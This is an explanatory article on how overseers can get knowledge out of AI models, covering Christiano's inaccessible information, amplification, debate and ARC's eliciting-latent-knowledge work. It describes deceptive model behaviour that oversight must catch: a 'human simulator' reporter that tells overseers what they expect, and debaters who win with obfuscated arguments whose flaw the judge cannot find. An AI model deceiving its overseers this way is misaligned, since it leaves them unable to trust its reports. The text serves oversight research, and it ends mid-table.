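# Definitions of accessible information in machine learning oversight

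## What it means to ask whether a model's knowledge is accessible

A model trained to predict one thing often learns to represent other things that help with the prediction. In writing on AI oversight, accessible information is the part of a model's knowledge that its overseer can obtain, where the overseer is the person, team or assisted team that judges or trains the model. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as obtaining it, and the same fact can be accessible under one definition but not another.

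*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) illustrates the problem with a very good model of what Alice will say next. An overseer can train and test this model by comparing its predictions with Alice's actual words. The model may also represent Alice's thoughts in detail, since what she thinks explains what she says. But training rewarded only predictions of her words, so the model may be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" The overseer has to ask what Alice would say under various conditions and infer her thoughts from that. Christiano called information about her thoughts inaccessible, and thought it very plausible that AI systems will build up important knowledge of this sort.

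### Christiano's two mechanisms

His definition starts from two ways in which information becomes accessible.

Under one definition, a claim is accessible if the overseer can check it using other information that is already accessible. A claim about what Alice will do tomorrow is accessible because the overseer can wait and see, but a claim about what she is thinking is not. Randomized experiments also let the overseer check, at least probabilistically, what Alice would do in a given situation, but only if the experiment can create that situation.

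The other is transfer. The simplest model that outputs some accessible information X will probably output other things as well, and if Y is among them then Y also counts as accessible, even though nobody can check it. Christiano's example is a model trained to predict the next minute, hour or day. If the simplest such model is an accurate physical simulation, it might also stay accurate for a month or a year. He found this sort of transfer "kind of dicey" and did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible. He was more pessimistic about Alice's thoughts. The simplest predictor of her behaviour might well contain a good model of her thinking, but turning that model into a description people can understand takes extra machinery, which he called the "last mile", and predicting her behaviour doesn't require it.

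Information is then accessible if it belongs to the smallest set that is closed under both mechanisms, and inaccessible otherwise. "Closed" means that applying either mechanism to members of the set never leads outside it. Christiano kept to prose, but the definition is easy to put in symbols. Write check(S) for the facts that the overseer can check given the facts in S, and by(X) for whatever else the simplest model that outputs X also outputs. A set S is closed when

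check(S) ⊆ S, and by(X) ⊆ S for every X ⊆ S.

The word "smallest" matters more than it may seem to. The set of all facts is also closed, trivially, so without that word everything would be accessible. It excludes circular support as well. Suppose an overseer could confirm that a server's logs are intact if she knew that the monitoring tool was sound, and could confirm that the tool was sound if she knew that the logs were intact. Some closed sets contain both facts. The smallest one contains neither, unless she has another way to reach one of them. (A smallest set does exist, provided that learning more never stops an overseer from checking something: the intersection of all the closed sets is then itself closed.)

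Christiano gave ten pairs of examples, each with a candidate for accessible information and a neighbouring candidate for inaccessible information. Four of them are:

- what my financial statement shows, against how much money I really have;
- whether a machine will break tomorrow, against whether one of its components has damage that is hard to observe;
- what I see on my computer screen, against whether someone has compromised the computer;
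- whether an argument is convincing, against whether it is correct.

The bank example shows why the clause "given other accessible information" is needed. An account holder can directly check only what the statement will show. Whether the money is there depends on who effectively controls the account and on what would happen if the holder tried to spend it. If those facts are inaccessible, the real balance may be inaccessible too, even though the holder can read the statement.

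Christiano acknowledged that checking comes in degrees, but in the essay he counted as checkable anything that the overseer can test even once during training. A fact that takes a year of laboratory work to establish therefore has the same status as one that the overseer can check at a glance. The transfer mechanism also has an important gap, because the overseer by assumption cannot check Y and so has no direct way to notice if the simplest model outputs a wrong value for it. So Y should count as accessible only where the transferred answers are correct, and even then the overseer needs some reason to trust them. The mechanism also refers to the simplest model that would output X, which may differ from the model actually trained.

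### Amplification, distillation, HCH and debate

Christiano had two existing proposals in mind, both meant for supervising models on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided.

Amplification makes a human overseer more capable by providing many assistants, either models or humans, to delegate to. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building up a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems. The human breaks a question that is too big into parts, gives the parts to copies of the current model, and combines their answers. In the next step, distillation, the developers train a model to produce directly the answers that the human and assistants reached slowly together. That model becomes the assistant in the next round, and the cycle repeats. *Supervising strong learners* reports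 that the method learned complex behaviours efficiently, though only in algorithmic environments, which are much tidier than the tasks that motivated it. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's scheme, likens it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by repeatedly training a network on the results of its own search.

HCH, which stands recursively for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized version of the delegation. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man, Hugh, who has a machine that perfectly imitates how he would answer questions if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no question ever gets answered. The process makes progress if he answers the questions he can and splits up the others. One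 commenter gave the example of a conjecture that Hugh could prove if he had three lemmas. He gives each lemma to a separate copy of himself, and each copy splits its lemma further if necessary.

We can only guess how much such a tree could work out. Another commenter asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person makes ten queries and thinks for one day, for a total of over a billion person-days. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least with a somewhat strengthened set-up. He added that most people were less optimistic.

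*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements until a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. In the paper's running example, the question is where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh the point once an agent has raised it.

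The debate scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, the theoretical gain is large. A judge limited to polynomial-time computation (roughly, computation whose running time grows manageably with the size of the question) can directly verify answers only to problems in the class NP, which have short, easily checked proofs. With optimal debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The paper's experimental evidence is modest by comparison. A digit classifier that saw only six pixels of an image went from 59.4% accuracy to 88.9% when two agents competed to choose the pixels. Irving and colleagues also noted that two agents can't usefully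 debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin, which limits the information that debate can make accessible.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Christiano's later work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replaced Alice with a diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI system operates to keep the diamond safe. The system's central component is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches over many action sequences and carries out those whose predicted footage looks good by human standards. People can watch the predicted video, though they often cannot follow the actions themselves.

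Some action sequences leave the diamond missing while the camera footage still looks excellent. A sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they did not want to depend on them, partly because this defence might fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and partly because they disliked a situation in which the owner keeps buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system.

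They wanted to ask the predictor instead. They reasoned that it in some sense "knows" about the tampering, since it could not otherwise forecast so accurately what a tampered camera would show. They therefore added a reporter, which is a part of the model, or an additional model, that the overseer trains to answer questions about what the model knows. In the basic version, the reporter is a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation. The overseer trains it on scenarios simple enough for people to be confident of the right answers, and hopes it will also answer correctly about scenarios people cannot follow.

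This training may produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For instance, the predictor might keep a record of what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in categories such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and outputs the category they fall under. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and outputs that. The two give the same answers on the training scenarios if the human labelers are right about all of them, but the human simulator fits the labels better if the labelers make mistakes. If a plan lets the diamond be stolen while the camera still shows it on the pedestal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

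The 2020 essay already contained a rough version of the human simulator, an "instrumental policy" that responds to each question by working out which answer would most please the person training it. The vault example shows more clearly what the honest alternative would have to do. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

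### Two questions in one word

In both stories, the model is assumed to have the information already, and the problem is how the overseer could get it. Whether a model has the information and how an overseer could get it are separate questions, and with a real model either answer may be uncertain.

It is easy to confuse whether a model has some information with whether an overseer can get it. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets accurately many days ahead. They want the model to tell them the laws behind the motion, but they can't read the laws off its weights. They also can't reward it for stating the laws correctly, because they don't have the correct laws to check against, so they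 can only reward descriptions that are short and plausible. These obstacles concern whether the overseer can get the information. Flint assumed that the model has it, because he thought Newtonian mechanics was surely the most compact way to predict the planets far into the future. A commenter objected to this assumption, pointing out that people already had models that predicted positions in the sky in ancient times and that the trained model might be doing something similar. If so, no elicitation method could get Newton's laws from the model, and a method's failure to do so would not be evidence against it.

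Christiano's definition would also count a fact as accessible if an overseer could establish it by measurement, even if no model had any trace of it.

Six criteria are in use or on offer, and they divide over these questions.

| Criterion | Information is accessible when | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | the overseer can test a claim about it | Can the overseer get it? |
| Amplified judgment | humans with enough assistants to delegate to could work it out | Can the overseer get it, with help? |
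| Trained reporting | the overseer can train the model to report it, using only labels that people can produce | Both at once |
| Usable information | seeing the data improves the predictions of an observer with a limited set of prediction rules | Can this particular observer get it? |
| Probing | a small model can predict it from the larger model's internal activations | Does the model have it, in a readable form? |
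| Use | the model relies on it in producing its output | Does the model have it, and act on it? |

The right-hand column simplifies the criteria. Success at trained reporting answers both questions, but after a failure we can't tell whether the model lacked the fact or the training did not bring it out. Ascription universality, the most ambitious form of amplified judgment, compares the amplified humans with whatever beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to the model, so using it to address the second question requires some answer to the first. A model may also hold everything needed to derive a fact without having derived it, so whether it has the fact is not always a yes-or-no question.

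### Why the definition matters

Christiano thought that inaccessible information, though not dangerous in itself, would become a safety problem under three conditions: people care about inaccessible facts, such as whether they are really safe or only appear safe on camera; agents that can use such facts outcompete agents that cannot; and some AI systems do use them to gain influence. To illustrate the second condition, he described a company run entirely by A/B tests on metrics that are easy to check. It would sacrifice everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the maintainability of its code. He also argued that people need one particular quantity to be accessible to optimize for human flourishing, whereas a dangerous system needs only some long-term goal that it can pursue by accumulating influence. Rohin Shah, who summarized the essay for the Alignment Newsletter,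 a weekly digest of alignment research, wrote that we know how to train models only on information that is accessible to us, but we want models that also use inaccessible information.

Christiano therefore did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a scalable solution to alignment on their own. Sooner or later, a model would have inaccessible knowledge that amplification never produces, so the distilled models would never learn it. He still regarded iterated amplification, his own research programme, as by far the best concrete strategy available to scale up. He also suspected that the difficulty was not specific to amplification, and that no known approach made progress on it, at least in theory.

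Whether Christiano's claim about amplification and debate is right depends a good deal on what "inaccessible" means. If it means whatever an unaided overseer cannot check, then both methods ought to reach some inaccessible facts, since that is their purpose, and the open question is how many they miss. If it means whatever amplified humans could not work out, then amplification misses inaccessible knowledge by definition, and the only open question is whether models have any such knowledge. Under the probing criterion, the claim can fail in a different way, because amplification might miss a fact that is accessible in the sense that a probe reads it off easily. An experimenter testing the claim would first have to choose one of these meanings, and then specify who the overseer is, how much help the overseer gets, and what would show that the model had the fact to begin with.

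## What must be fixed before a criterion can be applied

The explanatory post *introduction to inaccessible information* loosely defines inaccessible information as "anything a model knows that an external agent cannot reliably learn". To apply this definition, we would first have to specify who the agent is, how much time and what equipment the agent has, and how many mistakes "reliably" allows.

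*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical case in which one missing detail can change whether information counts as accessible. Astronomers inferred the existence and position of Neptune, which is too faint for the naked eye, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Gottfried Galle first observed it through a Fraunhofer telescope in September 1846 and corrected the calculated position by one degree. Neptune's position was accessible to astronomers the week before if they were allowed telescopes. With just pen and paper, it was accessible only if an error of one degree is acceptable.

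### Six things to write down

Anyone who wants to apply a criterion should first write down:

- the question, and what counts as a right answer to it;
- the model, and the inputs it receives;
- the overseer, including what the overseer already knows;
- the budget, in hours of work and in compute;
- the tools the overseer may use, such as experiments, assistants or access to the model's weights;
- the reliability required.

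The first thing to fix is what counts as a right answer, which is less obvious than it looks. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that answers questions about the weather from the reports of one station, whose anemometer jams and from then on shows "no wind". The system should answer "no wind" if a right answer is one that matches the report, but should infer what it can from the other measurements if a right answer is one that matches the weather. The overseer must also decide whether they want to know about the wind or about what the system believes about the wind. Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it accurately reports its beliefs, so an honest agent with a false belief will give a false answer.

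The model's inputs and the overseer's abilities also need separate entries. A model may know more because it sees more, as Galle did with his telescope. It may also know more from the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR (laser ranging) feeds to a human. The human has all the drone's data but can't interpret the LiDAR points, so the drone may have much better guesses about the shape and distance of the objects around it. Some of that information would no longer be hidden from an overseer who had learned to read such points. "Latent" in "eliciting latent knowledge" has the same ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues point out that ARC never specified whose latent variables it meant, and they settle on those hidden from whoever is asking the questions. The model may observe these variables directly or may have to infer them too.

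ARC specified a compute budget: the method should need only a little more computation than training the same model without a reporter. This rules out some otherwise attractive approaches. Christiano and colleagues compared a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They thought the second might well take much more compute to train. If so, an overseer with unlimited compute could get the explanation, but one on ARC's budget could not. Friedl and colleagues set this issue aside by assuming that all agents make the best possible use of their models of the world. Their framework specifies precisely what each party observes, but it doesn't account for limits on an overseer's computing time.

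The level of reliability required affects how we interpret both theorems and experiments. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. Their result doesn't rule out a strategy that usually produces one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision, including training on easy questions in the hope of good answers to hard ones. Some new combinations did better than the existing methods in some cases, but no technique did reliably well on all three of their challenges. These results are encouraging only if a method that sometimes helps is enough.

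### ARC's restriction to narrow questions

Some questions have no settled answer, and it would be unfair to fail a reporter for getting them wrong. ARC therefore restricted itself to what it called narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the human, in cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. The human doesn't need to understand how the situation came about. A thief might empty the vault by some method beyond human understanding, but the statement "the diamond is not in the room" would still be clear. If the thief instead replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, it would be less clear that this was a robbery, and ARC did not want to judge methods on such cases.

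Friedl and colleagues build a similar restriction into their mathematics. They define a question as naming one variable in the environment and an answer as giving one of that variable's possible values, so a question whose meaning is unclear cannot be written down.

ARC cared most about questions of causal history. Suppose a predicted video shows people who look safe. The ordinary explanation is that they are safe and the camera works. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people might be actors trained to look happy. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the alternatives. It doesn't have to describe the alternative that happened, which may involve technology the human has never heard of. ARC would even accept the answer "it just happened by chance", provided the reporter didn't endorse the ordinary explanation.

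Christiano and colleagues worked through several border cases, and in most of them they replaced an unclear question with a clearer one about causes.

In the first, an AI system represents the world as constantly changing fields, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects. Someone asks whether this is the same chair she was sitting on a minute ago. If nothing unusual has happened, the system should answer yes, even though no single object in its picture of the world corresponds to the chair. Now suppose someone replaced the chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06 with parts chosen to look identical. Whether it is still the same chair may have no settled answer, but it would clearly be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. So an overseer who gets stuck on identity can ask instead why the chair looks the same.

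The strawberry case is similar, though the overseer has to trace the history further back. Someone asks an AI system to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. ARC did not expect a reporter to settle whether the result is really a strawberry, since it isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count. The overseer can ask whether the object came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on until she reaches a plant that existed before the AI system did anything strange. This works if she wanted an ordinary strawberry with an ordinary history. If she would have accepted a good enough manufactured one, she can't judge from its history whether it is good enough.

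Miasma is a harder case because the human's concept is mistaken. The overseers believe that bad air causes influenza, while the AI system knows about viruses. Suppose ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such clusters. ARC's intuition was that the system should say miasma was present, since something real did cause the cluster, but that it should say miasma was not the cause if a poisoner had obtained the guest list. So even a mistaken concept can be applied better or worse. But ARC would never have accepted a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements, and ARC considered what the system should say to be more a question of philosophy than of machine learning. Narrow elicitation also doesn't require the system to explain germs, so the overseers could receive the intended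 answer in every case and still believe in miasma.

Under this restriction, a narrow reporter may attribute an outcome to chance when the human has no model of its cause, even if someone arranged it. In the last case, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. ARC would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people don't expect a better explanation of such a choice and the machines work through details of brain chemistry that people don't understand. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob answers "Paris", she assumes he learned the fact and is recalling it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and is producing the word, "he learned it in school" is unambiguously false.

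### Whether narrow questions are enough

ARC thought there was a good chance that narrow elicitation would suffice for deploying powerful AI safely. It argued that people don't need to settle the hard questions about what they want if AI systems keep them safe and give them time to grow wiser. It also argued that if the world is going well, it should be clear whether people are alive and healthy, so a borderline case means something has already gone wrong.

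Christiano and colleagues sketched how narrow elicitation could guide an AI system's choices. Asking "How good are the consequences of this action?" would go far beyond narrow elicitation, so a person only chooses which possible version of herself tomorrow she would most trust to take over, using plain questions such as whether that person has eaten. Tomorrow's self chooses a successor in the same way, and after many steps the chain reaches someone wise enough to judge the distant consequences. The sketch assumes, among other things, that it is relatively easy to keep people safe while the AI system gathers resources on their behalf.

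The main doubt comes from the random number, because a reporter that may describe arranged events as chance can't warn people about influences they have no concept of. Christiano and colleagues imagined a highly skilled marketer who wants the world to make paperclips and chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote her life to paperclips. Nothing along the way looked wrong to her, and she would pass a daily check that she was fed and unharmed.

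Suppose a person comes to care about paperclips after watching an advertisement. Rather than extend the reporter to cover this case, ARC proposed comparing her with the many versions of her who might have watched other advertisements. She had no strong preference among the advertisements in advance, and almost none of the resulting people care about paperclips, so the one who does is suspect. This reasoning can fail. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, averaging over atmospheres would make madness look like the normal result of reflection, and ordinary air look like the manipulation. ARC suggested a presumption in favour of conditions close to those people are adapted to. It also acknowledged that the comparison requires the AI system to answer counterfactual questions, which could remain an open problem even after narrow elicitation is solved. The argument that narrow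 questions are enough therefore depends on a second method that ARC had only sketched.

### A constructed example: 1,000 patches

In this hypothetical example, a model has reviewed 1,000 patches, which are small changes to a piece of software, and 100 of them contain a hidden fault. The overseer is an engineer who knows the software. She can tell how much work it would take to check each patch, but she cannot tell whether it is faulty until she has done that work.

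| Patches | Work to settle one | Work to settle all | Hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 quick | 2 hours | 600 hours | 30 |
| 400 slow | 20 hours | 8,000 hours | 40 |
| 300 irreproducible | no amount is enough | none possible | 30 |

The question about each patch is whether it makes the software violate its written specification under some condition that has arisen in use. An answer is correct if it is true, even if the model believes otherwise. The model has read every patch and the surrounding code, but how much it has worked out about the faults is left unspecified because several of the criteria are meant to determine that. The engineer has 600 hours and a machine on which to run tests, but no assistants and no access to the model's weights. Any conclusion she reaches about a patch is correct.

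The last 300 patches depend on conditions that nobody can reproduce, such as the exact timing of messages between two machines that no longer exist. Whether one of these patches failed is still a narrow question in ARC's sense, because it either failed under those conditions or didn't, and the engineer understands what failure would mean. "Is this patch elegant?" is not a narrow question, even about a patch that she can test in two hours.

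Even with everything else fixed, it matters whether we ask about one patch or many. The engineer can settle any single slow patch in 20 hours, but she can't settle all 400, because her 600 hours would cover only 30 of them even if she skipped the quick patches. Each fact in the group is therefore accessible on its own, even though the group as a whole is not. Success on a single fact also proves little about a method. A reporter that always answers "no fault" will be right about any sound patch we happen to pick, but it would have given the same answer if the patch had been faulty.

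Average accuracy hides this sort of failure. The reporter that always answers "no fault" is right about 900 of the 1,000 patches, or 90%, and finds none of the faults. Another reporter might answer correctly about all 700 quick and slow patches and answer "no fault" for the remaining 300. It is right 97% of the time, but it misses every fault in the only group the engineer could never check herself. If one missed fault could be disastrous, she should require correct answers on every patch, or at least a separate count for each group.

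ARC's worst case is more demanding still, because it covers models as well as questions. A training strategy has to work however training shapes the model internally, and one plausible model on which it fails is enough to reject it. Christiano and colleagues feared that a strategy suited to human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible. Critics of a strategy must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. For the patches, a critic could describe a model that correctly predicts the corrupted records left by an irreproducible fault, understands what the engineer means by a fault, and still answers "no fault" when she asks.

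## Accessible as what an overseer can check

Under the checking criterion, a claim is accessible if the overseer can tell a right answer from a wrong one within her budget. Someone else, perhaps the model, can propose the answer, but she needs a procedure that accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A procedure that accepts every answer is useless because it also accepts the wrong ones.

The engineer with the 1,000 patches could work alone, run experiments, or get help from models she doesn't trust. The number of claims that pass depends on which of these she is allowed to do.

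### Checking alone

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, because the smaller factor, 83, is the 23rd prime. Checking a proposed answer of 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. Two extra digits mean about ten times as many possible divisors to try, while the multiplication gets only slightly longer. For the product of two random primes that are each hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, though a laptop can check a proposed pair almost instantly.

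Only some claims have this advantage. To check that 8,051 has no prime factor below 80, an overseer has no pair of numbers to multiply and, without a better method, must divide by all 22 primes below 80.

The patches have the same asymmetry. On her own, the engineer can settle the 300 quick patches in her 600 hours, but that leaves no time for the slow ones. If the model gives her a failing test for each of the 40 faulty patches in the slow group, and she can run each test in an hour, she can confirm all 40 faults in 40 hours. Settling the whole slow group herself would take 8,000 hours. But no single test shows that a patch is sound. The other 360 slow patches come without a test, and she can infer little from that unless she has reason to think the model would have found and supplied a test for any fault.

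### Checking by experiment

Some claims can be checked only by an overseer who can run experiments. The engineer has a machine for running tests, which helps her check for intermittent faults, but the result is a probability. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, a faulty patch will still pass 100 runs 37% of the time. She needs about 300 clean runs to reduce that to 5%. She needs more if she requires greater reliability or wants to rule out rarer faults, and her budget may not allow them. A fault that appears once in a million runs would almost certainly go undetected in 300.

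Some counterfactual claims can't be tested by any experiment. A randomized trial can show that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, but not whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it, because nobody can run the same illness twice. Similarly, the model may have good evidence about which of the 300 irreproducible patches failed, but the engineer can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The checking criterion therefore classes all 300 as inaccessible, however large her budget.

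### What debate adds in theory

The failing tests were a simple form of help from an untrusted model, since the engineer could run them without trusting the model. Debate extends this help to claims that have no short piece of evidence by having a second model challenge the first model's output.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a way to describe the gain. Debate takes the judge from NP, the problems with short, easily checked proofs, to PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. To see how, write H(q, x) for an efficient judge's verdict on question q after reading a statement x. If one model makes a statement and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions of the form

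∃x H(q, x),

which means "there is a statement x that the judge accepts". This is NP. If a second model may reply with y, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or "there is an opening statement that no reply can defeat". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is an efficient judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines, because a standard theorem had already shown that every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form.

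A small version of their prime-counting example shows how such a debate works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 up to 50 and 10 above it, so she has to inflate one to reach 26. She says 11 for the upper half, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, correctly giving 6 primes from 51 to 75 but claiming 5 from 76 to 100, where there are 4. Bob points to the second part. After about seven steps only one number is left, perhaps 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that it is divisible by 7, and Alice loses. For a range up to 2^100, the debate would take only about 100 steps.

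The judge does very little computation here, but Bob does a great deal, because he must know how many primes each half contains to say which half is wrong. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cited takes roughly 2^50 steps (more than a quadrillion) for a range up to 2^100. Their theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they described the complexity results as "analogies only".

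### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes what can go wrong when debaters have limits. They ran debates between people, with human judges, on physics questions such as one about icebergs, and fixed several problems. One was that a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited them. They dealt with this by cross-examination, which saves a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement so that the opponent can ask the copy what it meant.

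Researchers studying debate as an oversight method found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a debater defends a wrong answer with a long chain of steps, a few of which are false, and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the two cases look nearly the same to the judge. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking ten steps at random will find it 1% of the time. Checking all 1,000 would work, but an overseer who could do that wouldn't need a debate.

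Factoring gives a simple illustration. RSA-2048 is a very large number that is known to be composite, but its prime factors are extremely hard to find. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number isn't prime and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which one, they could factor the number. Splitting the range further leaves the same problem.

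Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate, because a judge might learn that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in a proof about a test. Judges had no such clue in the physics arguments. Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe for making more such arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has made several false claims that help its case, but doesn't know which ones they are.

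They concluded that with debaters limited to polynomial time, an overseer can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. This loses most of the gain from NP to PSPACE. The loss is serious for the checking criterion because, as Barnes and Christiano noted, experts seem to be justifiably confident of many more answers than they could defend step by step to a layperson. A model that has learned from millions of examples to recognize fragile code might be in the same position.

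### Two replies, and what they assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having one debater write out the entire argument. The other debater points to a step it claims is wrong, and the human judges only that step. The honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

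They also covered judgements on which people disagree. In their example, a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study after predicting that three quarters of human raters would find it flawed. If the second model objects, raters look at that study, and the first model wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters. This version requires that small shifts in individual judgements move the final answer by at most K times as much, and the number of judgements grows with K². For a given K the number is constant, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for roughly 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, although these constants come from a proof and nobody would run an oversight programme with them.

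The more basic assumption is that somebody can write out an argument that a human could check in full, given enough patience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument may be far too long to write even when the AI system's computation is short. For a large software change, writing it would mean documenting why every piece of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting claims into parts but changed the second debater's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. They continue with that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

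Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by at most 1 point. Alice's reward depends on the size of the error she exposes, so she gains little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

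The theorem shows that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who can, on average, stop her from profiting by wrong answers. An honest Alice can win too, but only if she has a stable way to break the problem into subclaims and can answer every subclaim correctly. Stability means that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for a small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be overturned to change the majority, so ρ = 4. If an argument needs all q of its links to hold, ρ = q.

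If every breakdown Alice can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her argument even though her answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this to err on the side of safety, but it leaves some true claims uncheckable even though Alice can argue for them step by step. The guarantee can also be weak in practice. An honest Alice is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that minimum is about one four-millionth. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level, and with ten subclaims this factor is over a billion.

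The first version of this theorem, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, was wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error and are now among the co-authors. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies alternative protocols that use a single prover, for computations that rely on an outside source of answers, such as human judgement.

### Experiments with human and model judges

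The theorems describe ideal play and don't establish whether debate helps actual judges. Early results conflicted. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make people more accurate on questions about short stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did help on questions from the same collection. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the second team attributed its result to longer debates, the judges' chance to ask questions, and the fact that its judges couldn't read the story at all.

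Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observed that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the story. This suggests that some of the advantage came from debaters quoting passages the judge lacked. Quoting does make information accessible, but a benefit from quoting doesn't show that debate helps a judge who already has all the evidence and can't follow it.

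Later studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate also caused fewer harmful changes of mind, while consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

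In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. For each question, judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The model judges in the table received no such beliefs.

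| Judge | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
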